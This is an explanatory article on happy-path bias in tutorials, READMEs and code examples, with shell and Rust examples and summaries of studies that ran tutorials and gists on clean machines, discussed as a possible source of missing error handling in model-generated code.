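# Happy-path bias in tutorials, documentation and code examples used to pretrain language models

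## What happy-path examples leave out

Software developers use "happy path" for the course a program or procedure takes when every input is valid and every step succeeds. For a function that validates credit card numbers, this is the run in which the number passes every rule. Happy-path bias is the tendency of example text, or of a language model trained on such text, to show only this path. Installation guides, README files (the introductory notes that come with a software project) and forum answers have a reputation for this bias. A typical installation guide gives the commands that install a program on a clean machine, but seldom covers a machine that already has an older copy or a download that breaks off halfway.

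In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text and code that includes tutorials, documentation and code examples. A model that learned to program from examples without checks might well leave them out of its own programs. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences or rewards, and includes reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

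"Checks" here includes defensive checks and error handling. A defensive check tests a condition before the code acts on it, such as whether a value is null (absent) or within range. An existence check is a defensive check on whether a file, directory, program, user or service is already there. Error handling detects that an operation has failed and responds. Many programming languages have a try/catch block, which runs one piece of code and switches to another if an error occurs. In the shell, the program that runs typed commands on Linux and similar systems, error handling relies on the exit code, a number that each command returns when it ends. Zero usually means success and any other value means failure, as described in the manual page for GNU *cp*, the standard file-copying command.

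### One install snippet, run twice

The following five lines, invented but typical of a README, install a program called notes. REPO_URL stands for the address of the program's repository, which stores the project's files and their history.

```
mkdir notes
cd notes
git clone REPO_URL .
cp config.example config
createdb notes
```

The five lines make a directory, enter it, download the repository into it, copy a settings template to the file the program reads, and create a PostgreSQL database. On a clean machine with the right tools, they all succeed. The user then opens `config`, enters a password and a few preferences, and uses the program for a month. Then something breaks, and the user opens a new terminal in the original starting directory and pastes the five lines again.

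| Command | Clean machine | Second run, after the user has edited `config` |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir notes` | Creates the directory | Fails: the directory exists |
| `cd notes` | Enters it | Enters it |
| `git clone REPO_URL .` | Downloads the repository | Fails: the directory is not empty |
| `cp config.example config` | Creates `config` from the template | Succeeds: the template replaces the edited `config` |
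| `createdb notes` | Creates the database | Fails: the name is taken |

Three commands fail with visible error messages and do no damage. The third line runs Git, which clones into an existing directory only if that directory is empty, according to ManKier's *git-clone*, a copy of the program's manual page. PostgreSQL's *createdb* requires a name that no other database in the same installation has. The copy does the damage without printing anything. Arch Linux's *CP(1)* documents that `cp` by default replaces any file already at the destination, so the password and preferences are lost even though the command returns zero.

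The copy ran because a shell, by default, continues to the next line after a command fails. A user who sees three errors reasonably concludes that the installation failed, and has no sign that one of the other two commands did something irreversible.

A command can be idempotent and still be unsafe to repeat, because it may overwrite changes that somebody else made between runs. An operation is idempotent if running it several times leaves the system in the same state as running it once. The copy is idempotent, since two copies in a row produce the same `config` as one. But the glossary of Ansible, a tool for configuring machines automatically, adds the condition that the repetitions happen "without any intervening actions". The user's editing was an intervening action, so idempotence did not protect those edits.

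### Three separate omissions

The settings were lost because of a fresh-system assumption, the unstated premise that a machine has no earlier installation, files, settings or running services that matter. Checking whether `config` existed before the copy would have prevented the loss, but error handling on the copy would not, because the copy reported no error. Stopping the script at the failed `mkdir` would also have saved the file, but only because that earlier line happened to fail.

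Examples also leave out failure handling, and this omission can cause harm even on a machine with no earlier installation. Suppose the user lacks permission to create a directory in the current location. `mkdir` fails, `cd` fails because there is nothing to enter, and the shell runs the remaining three lines in the current directory. If that directory holds other files, the clone fails too, and then the copy fails because there is no template. `createdb` may still succeed, which leaves a database for a program that isn't there. The snippet doesn't test the exit code after `mkdir` or `cd`, and a prior check for an existing `notes` would not have caught the problem.

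Happy-path examples can also leave out checks on inputs. Suppose the author lets users choose a location by replacing `notes` in the first two lines with `"$BASE/notes"`, where `BASE` is a variable that the user sets. If the user leaves it empty, the path becomes `/notes`, at the top of the file system. For a user with administrator rights, creating the directory, cloning and copying all succeed there. The program ends up in the wrong place even though the machine was fresh and no step failed, and only a check on the value of `BASE` would have caught the error.

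People often group these omissions under "no error handling", which causes problems for measurement. Counting missing try/catch blocks can help measure unhandled failures, but it would miss the overwritten settings and the misplaced directory.

Existence checks also apply to things the snippet needs. A bare machine has no Git, so the third line fails with exit code 127, which The Open Group's shell standard (2024) reserves for a program the shell could not find. `createdb` needs a running database server as well as its own program file. The snippet therefore presupposes a machine that has all the right tools but nothing left over from an earlier setup of the same project.

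### Stopping, skipping and overwriting

A guarded version of the snippet could look like this:

```
set -e
mkdir -p notes
cd notes
if [ ! -d .git ]; then
    git clone REPO_URL .
fi
if [ ! -e config ]; then
    cp config.example config
fi
if ! psql -d notes -c 'SELECT 1' > /dev/null 2>&1; then
    createdb notes
fi
```

The clone now runs only if there is no `.git` directory, where Git keeps its records, and the copy only if there is no `config`. The script then tries to connect to the database with `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, and creates the database if the connection fails. If the server is down, `createdb` also fails and the script ends with an error, as it should. The result on a clean machine is the same as before, and a second run leaves everything unchanged, including the edited settings. The script is now twelve lines instead of five, which makes the commands the reader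 came for harder to pick out, and authors often leave such checks out on purpose.

This version of the script skips whatever already exists. A script could also stop or overwrite, and `cp` offers all three behaviors. In the July 2026 version that Arch Linux documents, `cp` overwrites by default. The option `--update=none` skips an existing file and counts that as success, while `--update=none-fail` also skips it but reports it and returns a failure code.

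Stopping is the safest option for the user's data but the least convenient, because a person has to work out what is there and decide what to do. Skipping suits scripts that run repeatedly, but it accepts anything with the right name. A `config` left over from a three-year-old version passes the test above, and so does an empty database left by an interrupted installation. Overwriting is sometimes what a user wants. Debian's `git-force-clone` command resets an existing repository to match the remote one, which is faster than deleting it and cloning again, and its manual page has a warning in capitals that this destroys all local work. The install snippet also overwrites, but it gives no warning, and its author probably never decided that it should overwrite.

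Even the people who maintain these tools disagree about whether a skipped step is a success or a failure. The older option `cp -n` means "do not overwrite". In version 9.2 of the GNU tools, it began to return a failure code when it skipped a file, and a user asked on the bug tracker whether that was deliberate (GNU, 2023). A reply reported that the change had also affected a build script at Gentoo, a Linux distribution, where the maintainers concluded that their own script had been wrong. A later patch by Brady restored the silent skip and marked the option as deprecated, because its exit code differed from that on other platforms. A tutorial that recommends `cp -n` protects the user's file in either case, but whether a script continues after a skip can depend on the machine's version of `cp`.

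Package managers, the programs that install and upgrade software on most Linux systems, handle this better. Debian's package manager, dpkg, keeps a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, for the version of each configuration file it last installed, so it can detect whether the user has edited the file. If the user has edited it and the new package doesn't change it, dpkg keeps the user's version. If both have changed it, dpkg prompts the user to choose what to do, as Hertzog (2010) explained in a guide to Debian upgrades. The guarded script has no such record and can test only whether a file is present.

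Tools can also lack existence checks. Git has an option to store a repository's records in a separate directory. Until July 2020, cloning with that option destroyed anything already in the directory, because the code treated any existing directory as empty. Wijen (2020), in *git clone*, added the missing check.

### What set -e and mkdir -p do, and what they hide

Two devices in the guarded script are common in advice on safe shell scripts. Each does less than it seems to.

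`mkdir -p` creates a directory along with any missing parent directories. If the directory already exists, The Open Group's *mkdir* (2024) requires the command to ignore it without error and return zero. This is useful for ensuring that a directory exists, but it removes the one warning plain `mkdir` gave at the top of the snippet, that `notes` already existed and might belong to another program. If a parent directory in the path is misspelled, plain `mkdir` fails because that parent doesn't exist, but `mkdir -p` creates it.

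`set -e` makes the shell exit as soon as a command returns a nonzero exit code, so the author doesn't have to check for errors after every line. The Wooledge wiki, a community reference on shell scripting, explains the problem with this in *Why doesn't set -e (or set -o errexit, or trap ERR) do what I expected?* Many commands return nonzero even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, `[ ! -e config ]` returns nonzero whenever `config` exists, and a script that exited there would be useless. `set -e` therefore ignores a nonzero code from a command that `if` or `while` tests, and from any command to the left of `&&` or `||`, the operators that run a second command depending on the result of the first.

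The exemptions let real failures through. In a pipeline, where one command feeds its output to the next, the shell normally uses only the exit code of the last command. Many installation guides consist of one such line, which downloads a script and passes it to a shell. If the download fails and delivers nothing, that shell runs an empty script and returns zero, so `set -e` is not triggered. The `pipefail` setting makes a pipeline fail if any part of it fails. However, the Wooledge wiki points out that this can end a script just because a command such as `head` closed the pipe after reading the first line it needed.

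The problem with `set -e` is worse in functions. The manual page *set(1p)*, from IEEE and The Open Group (2017), gives the example of a function that starts a server and then prints that the server started successfully. The script calls it with something like `start || echo failed`, so that a message appears if the start fails. But because the call is to the left of `||`, the shell ignores `set -e` throughout the function, so the author's own error handling turns off the automatic kind. If the server fails to start, the function still prints its success message, and the script never prints "failed".

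Short explanations of `set -e` are a small example of happy-path writing because they tend to leave out its pitfalls. In *when bash scripts bite*, the trading firm Jane Street quotes the top two search results for writing safe scripts. Both describe the setting as ending the script when any command fails. Jane Street then describes one of its own production scripts that failed silently. Experienced users disagree about what to do. Of the three contributors who sign a recommendation on the Wooledge wiki, two prefer explicit error checks and one would use `set -e` while watching for its pitfalls.

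None of these exceptions explains the lost settings, because `cp` returned zero and `set -e` responds only to failures. Even so, `set -e` would, by luck, have saved the settings in the original snippet. If the five lines are saved as a script with `set -e` at the top, the second run stops at `mkdir`. If the author changes that line to `mkdir -p` to avoid the error, the run stops at `git clone` instead. If the author then guards the clone too, the script reaches the copy and overwrites `config`. Each change is sensible in itself, but each removes an error that had protected the user's file. A script with some guards can therefore be more dangerous than one with none, which is a reason to be wary of any measure that only counts checks.

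### Two claims to keep apart

The first claim that needs evidence is that the tutorials, documentation and code examples in training data omit checks. An invented snippet can show that a missing check does harm, but not how often real examples lack one. The useful comparison is with working code, because if working code omits the same check, the omission is not specific to examples.

The second claim is that models omit checks because the example text does. Generated scripts show the same gaps, but this similarity doesn't establish the cause. Pretraining data also contain a lot of working code. Post-training might reward short answers, or programs that pass tests in which nothing goes wrong. A request that doesn't mention an earlier installation also gives a model little to indicate that it should protect one. To support the causal claim, a study would have to change only the training text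 and find that the omissions change too.

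## Why authors leave checks out: a laboratory study and writing guides

Leaving a check out of an example is often a deliberate choice, and one laboratory study recorded programmers making that choice. In *Selection and Presentation Practices for Code Example Summarization*, Ying and Robillard (2014) asked 16 programmers to shorten code from the official Android guides. The researchers drew 52 fragments at random from 166 candidates, each at least ten lines long. Three people shortened each fragment to at most three lines, as if for a search engine's results page, which produced 156 summaries.

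The researchers recorded more than 26 hours of the participants talking through their decisions as they worked. All 16 had at least a year's experience with Java, the main language of Android programs at the time. Seven had developed software professionally, and ten came from the computer science school at McGill University.

### What the programmers cut

When an operation fails in Java, it usually throws an exception. Java's try/catch block, called a try statement, can also have a `finally` block, which runs whether or not anything failed, for example to close a file. Participants who kept any part of a try statement kept the `try` block but never a `catch` or `finally` block.

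| Part of the code | Times available | Times kept |
|---|---|---|
| Method declaration | 210 | 184 |
| Conditional structure (such as `if` or `switch`) | 165 | 65 |
| `try` block | 9 | 9 |
| `catch` block | 9 | 0 |
| `finally` block | 3 | 0 |
| Import declaration | 21 | 0 |
| Comment | 702 | 33 |

The parts of a try statement count as "available" only when the participant kept some of that statement. Participants left out import declarations, which name the libraries a program uses, just as completely. A program can't run without them, but they look much the same across examples.

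One participant described exception handling in similar terms, as "part of almost all standard code". Another expected the reader's editor, Eclipse, to flag the missing handler. A third, working on an example with sockets, the endpoints of a network connection, thought that anyone who used them would already know that they throw exceptions. This participant also stated a general rule that is close to a definition of the happy path, that an example should first of all "assume everything is OK".

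The argument about the editor holds for some Java exceptions. The compiler rejects a program that neither handles nor declares certain exceptions, including those that can occur when reading a file, and the editor shows the error. But the compiler accepts a program that never checks for null, or one that overwrites an existing file. The shell doesn't compile anything first, so it would run the install snippet from the previous section without any such warning.

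Participants also cut alternatives unrelated to exceptions. In more than a third of the `if` and `switch` statements, they kept only one of the blocks. One participant kept a dialog's OK button and dropped the Cancel button.

Participants did keep some code to protect readers. Four said they included easily missed parts, such as `onResume`, a method that Android calls when a screen comes back into use. Another easily missed part was a call to the parent class, which one participant was unhappy to have removed because a reader who copied the short version could miss it. These decisions depended on guesses about what readers would add themselves, and the guesses varied. The participant who said that people forget `onResume` left it out of a different example, reasoning that anyone attempting something that advanced would know it.

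Readers may also do less than the authors expect. Four participants thought it was important for a summary to compile, mostly so they could copy and paste the code. One of them, a self-described "very lazy person", would search for a snippet, copy it and pretend to have written it.

### How far the study reaches

The three-line cap explains much of the result. In the usual layout, a `try` block and a `catch` block with one statement each take five lines, so a participant could include both only by fitting them onto fewer lines. Because three people summarized each fragment, the nine `try` blocks may come from as few as three places in the Android guides, and the three `finally` blocks from one. All the material covers a single technology, and Ying and Robillard make no claim about how common these practices are elsewhere.

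The spoken reasons are better evidence than the counts. Participants could have said there was no room, but they gave reasons that would also apply to a ten-line example. Still, the cap had more or less forced the cuts they were explaining. The study also doesn't separate defensive checks from other conditional structures, so the 65 that participants kept could include many null checks or hardly any.

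Short examples are popular outside the laboratory as well. Ying and Robillard summarize an earlier study by Nasehi, Sillito, Maurer and colleagues (2012), *What makes a good code example?*, which looked at highly rated answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The code in these answers was typically fewer than four lines long and shorter than similar code in other answers to the same question. It left out details the researchers considered unnecessary, and sometimes had a comment or an ellipsis where the reader would have to fill something in. A three-line summary is therefore less artificial than it sounds. But short code isn't necessarily unsafe, since some tasks need no check, and code length alone doesn't show how often forum answers leave out a check they need.

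Official documentation, by contrast, does not always leave out error handling. Buse and Weimer (2012) studied the examples in the documentation of the JDK, Java's standard development kit, while designing a tool that writes examples automatically. According to Ying and Robillard, Buse and Weimer found exception handling in many of these examples and built it into the tool. "Many" is not a rate, so this does not establish how common such examples are. A likely reason for the difference is that the JDK examples had no three-line limit. A complete Java example also has to compile, which sometimes requires handling an exception or declaring it.

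### Tutorials that start from a new server

Some publishers set out in writing what a tutorial should assume. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers and publishes many tutorials on running them, tells authors to include every command a reader needs to get from the first login on a "brand new server" to a working setup. Authors test a tutorial by following it exactly as written on fresh servers, and editors then test it again.

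An author's machine has accumulated tools and settings over the years, and a step that depends on one of them will work there but fail for readers who don't have it. Testing the instructions on a fresh server exposes this problem, but it can't show what the same commands would do to a server that already runs a website.

DigitalOcean states each tutorial's assumptions in an opening list of prerequisites, such as a server set up according to a particular earlier tutorial. Testers have to follow those earlier tutorials exactly so that everybody begins from the same point. Readers who start at the top can compare the list with their own machine, but those who arrive from a search and copy the commands from the third step probably won't, and the commands usually don't check whether the prerequisites are met.

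In a separate guide to technical practice, DigitalOcean tells authors not to use the `-y` flag with `apt`, the program that installs software on Ubuntu and Debian. Before a larger installation, `apt` prints how many packages it will add, upgrade and remove, then waits for confirmation. The `-y` flag skips that confirmation. Without it, readers have to respond to the prompt themselves, and can stop if they see that `apt` is about to remove forty packages.

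The same guide tells authors to cover more than the happy path. They should explain where a service keeps its logs and, where possible, suggest how to diagnose common failures. They should always test changes to a web server's configuration, for instance with `nginx -t` for Nginx. In a tutorial, though, this test is usually a command on its own line, so someone has to read the output and decide whether to continue.

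Refactoring English's *Rules for Writing Software Tutorials*, first published in January 2025, gives the opposite advice on prompts. It recommends adding `--yes`, the long form of `-y`, because readers paste several commands at once. Without it, `apt` stops for confirmation, takes the next pasted text as the answer and aborts. The guide also recommends joining commands with `&&` so that the shell stops at the first failure, which a reader might otherwise miss.

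With DigitalOcean's approach, a person can object before anything happens, but only if they are paying attention. With Refactoring English's, the shell catches a failed command even if nobody is watching, but no one sees the list of packages before `apt` acts on it. Neither `&&` nor `set -e` helps when a command succeeds and overwrites something.

Another of the rules shows how this can happen. Refactoring English gives the example of changing a computer's name, which Linux keeps in a small text file. Editing the file by hand is tedious, so it recommends a single command that replaces the file's contents. That is harmless for a file with one word in it, but the command lets a reader overwrite a file without first seeing its contents, which an editor would show.

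### A point for assuming nothing is installed

The fresh-system assumption can even count in a project's favor. In *Methodology for Assessing the State of the Practice for Domain X*, Smith, Carette and colleagues (2021) describe a way to grade research software, the programs scientists use to produce or analyze results. An assessor takes about 30 programs from one field and answers 108 questions about each. On one of the installation questions, a program earns a point if its instructions are written as if the person installing it has none of the packages it depends on.

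The assessors install each program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. This gives every program the same clean start and avoids conflicts with existing libraries. Instructions earn another point if they form a single series of steps, and another if there are fewer than ten steps.

These criteria are sensible, and some concern failure. A program earns a point for telling users how to confirm that the installation worked, and loses two if the installation breaks without a descriptive error message. The assessors also try to uninstall the program and note any problems. But none of the questions covers what happens when an older copy is already there.

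The question about dependencies covers only half of the fresh-system problem. Instructions written for a system with nothing installed will include steps for installing Git and a database server, which were missing from the snippet in the previous section. They may still not account for an earlier version, database or settings file that is already there. Instructions could get every point under the method of Smith and colleagues and still erase a user's settings on the second run. Adding a separate branch for people who are upgrading might even lower the score by a point, because the steps would no longer form a single series.

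### Rules for code that readers will copy

The strongest written objection to happy-path examples comes from the programming language Rust. A Rust function that can fail returns a result containing either the value or an error, and the programmer has to decide what to do with it. These two lines both read a file:

```
let text = std::fs::read_to_string("config").unwrap();
let text = std::fs::read_to_string("config")?;
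```

In the first line, `unwrap` takes the value if there is one. If the file is missing, it panics, which normally ends the program. In the second line, the question mark also takes the value, but on failure it returns the error to the calling function, which can handle it.

The Rust library team's *Rust API Guidelines* tell authors to use the `?` operator in examples instead of `unwrap`. The team's reasons are that users often copy example code verbatim, "like it or not", and that unwrapping an error should be a conscious decision by the user. The people who wrote the Java summaries expected readers to add the error handling later, whereas the Rust team expects that many readers won't add it.

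Rust's documentation tool also helps keep such examples short. The question mark works only inside a function that can itself return an error, so a complete example needs several extra lines around the one being demonstrated. Authors can mark those lines so that the tool compiles them during testing but leaves them off the page. If a reader pastes the visible line into a function that can't return an error, the compiler rejects it and the reader has to decide how to handle the error, as the guideline intends.

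*Using unwrap() in Rust is Okay*, by the maintainer of a Rust text-searching library, disputes the rule. It argues that a documentation example demonstrates one facet of a library and can't realistically be expected to model good practice in every other respect, especially if the extra code distracts from the point. The maintainer has nonetheless been moving away from `unwrap` in examples, because the question mark operator now takes so little effort. The maintainer also says that real programs usually add context to an error, such as which setting was invalid, and admits to leaving this out of documentation examples. An example that uses the question mark passes the error on without showing how to handle it.

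*Use ? instead of unwrap in examples (#458)*, a change to one Rust library, follows the guideline for errors but keeps `unwrap` for optional values, which may be absent. Using `?` on those values would have meant creating an error first, which the contributor found awkward. The examples therefore gained error handling but still had no defensive check for a missing value.

Google Cloud's *Error Handling*, a page for C++ programmers, acknowledges that the company's code samples often have minimal error handling. A typical sample only throws the error. Google Cloud warns readers not to take this as a best practice, and explains that it wants to show that some handling is necessary without obscuring the example. The page also includes two fuller examples that test for a failure and print a message. But a programmer who finds a minimal sample through a search engine may never see the warning.

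Google Cloud's *SAMPLE FORMAT*, an older set of rules for Java samples, is more specific about which errors a sample should handle. Samples should show how to handle common errors caused by misusing the service, but pass errors from the surrounding environment, such as a missing file, up to the calling code. If a sample can't reasonably fix a problem, such as a missing resource, its author may leave a comment telling the user what to do. Samples that follow these rules therefore mostly don't deal with the state of the user's machine, where existence checks matter most.

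The rules for testing those samples have a similar effect. Tests that create something on Google's servers should give it a unique name and delete it afterwards, even if the test fails. Google Cloud needs this because many tests run at the same time. As a result, a sample that creates a storage area called `my-data` may never run when that name is already taken until a customer runs it twice.

Microsoft's *coding conventions* for examples in the documentation of .NET, its programming platform, warn against a different mistake, which is catching exceptions that the code can't properly handle. They also advise against catch-all handlers. A handler that catches everything and carries on can hide a failure that would otherwise stop the program. By this standard, an example with no `catch` block may be better than one with a careless block.

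### The reader as error handler

Most of these rules depend on a person to complete the example. Someone answers the `apt` prompt, reads the output of `nginx -t`, or replaces Google's thrown error with something suitable. In the Android study, the reader was expected to know about socket exceptions already or to respond when Eclipse flagged a problem. An example without checks is therefore reasonable teaching, because the author can supply the part specific to the task and leave the rest to the reader.

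Leaving error handling for readers to add works less well when they only copy the code. According to *Code examples*, in the Microsoft Manual of Style, developers often copy examples from documentation into their own code or adapt them. An explicit goal of Google Cloud's Java rules is that users can paste a sample and run it with as few changes as possible. When a sample runs immediately, users have little reason to add the error handling its author left out.

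Tutorials also record little of what readers do themselves. Someone who follows a tutorial may notice that a directory already exists, open it, recognize an old project and choose another name, but the text still shows `mkdir notes` followed by `cd notes`. A model pretrained on that text has no record of what careful readers did between the two commands. This could plausibly lead models to generate code without checks, but the writing guides can't show that models learn the omission this way.

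The guides record what a few publishers ask for, not how authors behave, and a README in a small project may follow no guide at all. They are still useful because the reasons they give for leaving checks out suggest that many omissions would persist even if every author were careful.

Some guidance is now written with AI readers in mind. A section of Microsoft's *Pragmatic Rust Guidelines* on making code easier for AI agents to work with recommends thorough examples that follow the Rust team's rule against `unwrap`. Microsoft also argues that Rust's compiler can often make up for what agents fail to understand, much as one participant in the Android study relied on Eclipse. It presents this as practical advice and reports no test of whether agents handle errors better when the examples include error handling.

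## What happens when tutorials and installation guides are run

Running a tutorial's commands exactly as written is a direct way to find out what it leaves out. *Docable* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2020) did this with 663 tutorials for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Of these, 224 came from DigitalOcean and 339 from Vultr, which both rent out servers, and 100 came from Linuxize, a tutorial site. DigitalOcean's writing rules require tutorials to include every command a reader needs on a new server, so its tutorials, at least, should run on one.

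### Running the commands as written

For each tutorial, the researchers started a new virtual machine with the matching version of Ubuntu. A program ran the text of each code block as a shell command, in the order the blocks appeared on the page. A block succeeded if it returned exit code zero. If a command was still running after ten minutes, the program stopped the tutorial and recorded the remaining blocks as unreachable.

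Only 13% of the 14,876 blocks succeeded. Three quarters of the tutorials timed out, many because `apt` was waiting for someone to confirm an installation. The researchers then added the `-y` flag to every `apt` command and ran everything again.

| Outcome | As written | With `-y` added |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that succeeded | 1,935 (13%) | 3,916 (26%) |
| Blocks that failed | 3,172 (21%) | 5,646 (38%) |
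| Blocks never reached | 9,769 (66%) | 5,314 (36%) |
| Tutorials that timed out | 498 (75%) | 261 (39%) |

The flag doubled the number of successes mainly by letting the program get further. Among the blocks it reached, the success rate rose only from 38% to 41%. The timeouts are also weak evidence of the quality of the writing, since DigitalOcean, for example, tells authors to leave the flag out.

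The researchers inspected 787 of the blocks and found 573 commands, 111 pieces of text that belonged in a file, 93 samples of output and 10 other items, such as a web address. More than a quarter were therefore not commands and had little chance of running properly. The 26% measures how far a program gets by pasting every block into a shell, and a person who reads the text between the blocks would do better.

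### How one failure leads to others

The exit codes from the second run give a rough idea of what went wrong.

| Exit code | Failed blocks | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 2,393 | The shell could not find the command |
| 1 | 2,032 | General error |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 307 | The service does not exist |
| 100 | 269 | `apt-get` could not find the package |
| None | 261 | The command was still running after ten minutes |
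| 6, 128 or 255 | 164 | Often a placeholder, such as `example.com`, that nobody had replaced |
| 2 | 134 | The command could not open a file |
| Other | 86 | Dead web addresses and rare errors |

Code 127 accounts for 42% of the failures. Some of these came from running sample output or file contents as commands, but others followed from an earlier failure. Suppose a tutorial installs a web server, starts it and then tests its settings. If `apt-get` can't find the package, the first command returns 100. The second returns 5 because the service doesn't exist, and the third returns 127 because the server's program is missing. One fault has then produced three failed blocks. Mirhosseini and Parnin list such cascades among the reasons for the low success rate but don't count them, so the number of separate faults is unknown.

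Exit codes can also hide faults. This method would count the copy that overwrote the user's settings in the install snippet as a success.

### What a person's help changes

For a fairer test, the researchers drew a random sample of 40 tutorials and annotated the blocks by hand. The annotations specify how their tool, also called Docable, should treat a block, for example by saving the text as a file, answering "yes" at a prompt, or running the command as the administrator. The researchers skipped 131 blocks, such as early versions of a file that the tutorial builds up in stages. Of the remaining 656 blocks, 343 (52.3%) succeeded.

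None of the 40 tutorials ran successfully to the end. This is less surprising given that the average tutorial had about 16 blocks to run and failed if any one of them did. Even if each block independently had a 95% chance of working, fewer than half of 16-block tutorials would finish.

Some failures came from the test itself. The researchers marked 47 blocks as failed without running them, because the commands would have disrupted the test machine. The firewall tool `ufw`, for example, can cut the network connection used to send the commands. The success rate would still have been below 60% if all 47 had worked. Other tutorials required something the researchers didn't have, such as a registered domain name or a paid storage volume.

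### Four causes of failure

A tutorial can fail because a step is missing. One tutorial in the study ran commands as a user called `backup` but never created that user. Others left out `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. These gaps are in the happy path itself, so they stop even a reader who starts with a clean machine and makes no mistakes.

Tutorials also go out of date. In one case, the key for verifying downloaded packages had expired, which blocked the installation and most of the steps after it. The instructions may have been complete when the author wrote them.

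A command containing `your-server-ip` is a template for a human reader to fill in. If an automatic test runs the command without replacing the placeholder, the resulting failure is not evidence of missing checks.

Of the four causes, only unchecked assumptions about the state of the machine count as happy-path bias, because the commands work only if those assumptions hold. A Linuxize guide to installing Steam, a games platform, omitted `apt-get update`, which refreshes the machine's list of available packages. The installation works if that list is recent but can fail if it isn't. This kind of assumption is hard to distinguish from a missing step. An author whose own list was up to date would have had no reason to notice the omission.

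Mirhosseini and Parnin showed their findings to six documentation experts, including core contributors to Ansible and documentation leads at DigitalOcean. The experts recognized assumptions about the environment as a general problem. One said that "many tutorials assume you have things like a working database", as the `createdb` line in the install snippet does. The same expert wanted tutorials to assume less and cover more, since readers could skim what they already knew. Another pointed out that tutorials build on other tutorials, sometimes several levels deep.

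The experts disagreed about shortened examples. One thought cutting the unimportant parts of a settings file helped human readers, and noted that authors never meant these blocks for a machine. Another thought the cuts didn't help people, and admitted to making them "because I know what I'm looking for". A reader may replace the whole file with the fragment on the page, which in a tutorial on Django, a framework for building websites, would have deleted essential settings.

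One tutorial gave a command that shows whether the firewall is on but did not explain how to turn it on if it is off.

The study doesn't count the failures by cause, so it shows that some of them fit the description of happy-path bias but can't show what share the bias explains.

### Missing software in shared Python code

Shorter pieces of code fail for the same mix of reasons. In *Gistable*, Horton and Parnin (2018) ran 10,259 gists, which are snippets that programmers share on GitHub, each in a clean, isolated container with Python 2.7 and its standard libraries. Only 24.4% ran without an error, and 52.4% stopped because Python could not load a library.

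The researchers then tried the obvious fix for these import failures, installing a package with the same name as each missing library. Another 1,294 gists ran, bringing the total to 37%. The researchers asked 24 developers to work out a suitable environment by hand for a sample of the gists that still had import errors. The developers reported on 218 gists and couldn't find a working setup for 78 of them. The most common obstacle, in 70 cases, was that the package and the library had different names. Eight gists needed something like a settings file that the author hadn't included.

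The 24.4% for gists is close to the 26% for tutorials, but a gist is a whole program, whereas a code block in a tutorial is one step of many. The gist result may also overstate success, because a file that defines a function and never calls it counts as a success.

Most of these failures come from missing setup instructions, which gists seldom include. Changes in the language also cause failures. When Horton and Parnin ran the same gists under Python 3.6, syntax errors rose from 753 to 3,907.

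### What users and maintainers run into

People can work around many faults that stop a program, but they run into other problems. Salerno, Treude and Thongtanunam (2024), in *Open Source Software Development Tool Installation*, watched 18 students install programming tools over 24 sessions. Students struggled with unclear instructions in 11 sessions and followed instructions that didn't work in 8. In 12 sessions they couldn't tell whether an installation was making progress or had finished. A student who had just run every command for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, asked, "how can I check?" In a separate survey, 62 of 144 students said they had encountered instructions that didn't work.

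Instructions can fail on a computer that has older software installed. In one session, a student copied a command from the official instructions for MongoDB, a database, and got an error because the computer's command-line tools were "too outdated". A check that only tested whether the tools were installed would have passed. The student didn't know how to update them or how long it would take.

Project maintainers seem to pay more attention to what is missing from a new machine than to what is already on an old one. *Adapting Installation Instructions in Rapidly Evolving Software Ecosystems* (Gao, Treude and Zahedi, 2023) examined 1,168 changes to the installation sections of README files from a sample of 400 Python and Java projects.

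| Subject of the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up dependencies | 527 | 45% |
| Notes and troubleshooting | 70 | 6% |
| Checking that the installation worked | 13 | 1.1% |
| Upgrading | 6 | 0.5% |
| Uninstalling | 3 | 0.3% |

These are counts of edits, so they don't show what the README files contained. A project with good upgrade instructions from the start might never have needed to change them. Dependencies change often, which raises the share of edits about them. Even so, six edits about upgrading is few for projects that each had at least 500 recorded changes to their files. Some of the troubleshooting edits also dealt with machines that already had software installed, including one that explained what to do about an outdated copy of `docker-compose`, a tool for running containers.

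Gao and colleagues could identify a reason for about half of the edits, and many of the reasons involved changes in the software. New releases prompted 131 edits, changes to commands or file locations prompted 76, and dependency updates prompted 52. Incomplete content prompted 78, and errors in the instructions or other content prompted 48. The researchers also proposed a README template with sections for prerequisites, installation, usage, external documents, version history and support, but they describe no section for upgrading or uninstalling.

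Research code has similar gaps. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problem reports that users had filed about the code for 1,149 machine learning papers, which they divided into five groups by conference and track. In each group, 52% to 59% of the reports concerned a "silent wrong setup", in which the released files or settings don't match what the paper describes, even if the scripts run without an error. A test based on exit codes would miss many of these problems.

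Li and colleagues don't count incomplete installation instructions separately. They also included only papers with at least one reported problem, so their data can't show how common such problems are. But many of the problems can be found without running the code. The best AI agent in the study, which could read the paper and code but not run the code, found at least one problem related to a user's report for about 90% of the papers from a 2026 conference.

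### What a clean machine cannot show

The tutorial and gist experiments both started from clean machines, which is a sensible way to find missing pieces. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) recommends this practice to researchers who publish code. Work on AI agents that set up software often starts the same way. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) instructs its agent to assume a fresh, minimal Ubuntu container, and *EnvBench* (2025) runs setup scripts in containers so that they can't corrupt the host computer.

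But these experiments, like DigitalOcean's tests on fresh servers, can't show what the same instructions would do to a machine already in use. A tutorial whose steps all succeed in Docable could still destroy a reader's existing configuration.

### Running configuration scripts twice

The nearest known tests of setup steps on machines already in use are of configuration scripts, which administrators use to set up servers automatically. *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2013) studied scripts for the tool Chef. Administrators run these scripts periodically, so every step has to be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Chef's built-in steps are designed to be idempotent, but script writers can also insert ordinary shell commands, for which they have to add their own checks. One example script builds PHP from source only if `which php` finds no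 existing copy.

Each test began in a clean container. To simulate an interrupted run, the researchers ran part of a script, then restarted it from the first step and ran it to the end. Their tool recorded the state of the system before and after each step, including files, packages, users and running services. A step counted as non-idempotent if it succeeded once but failed or made a conflicting change on a later run.

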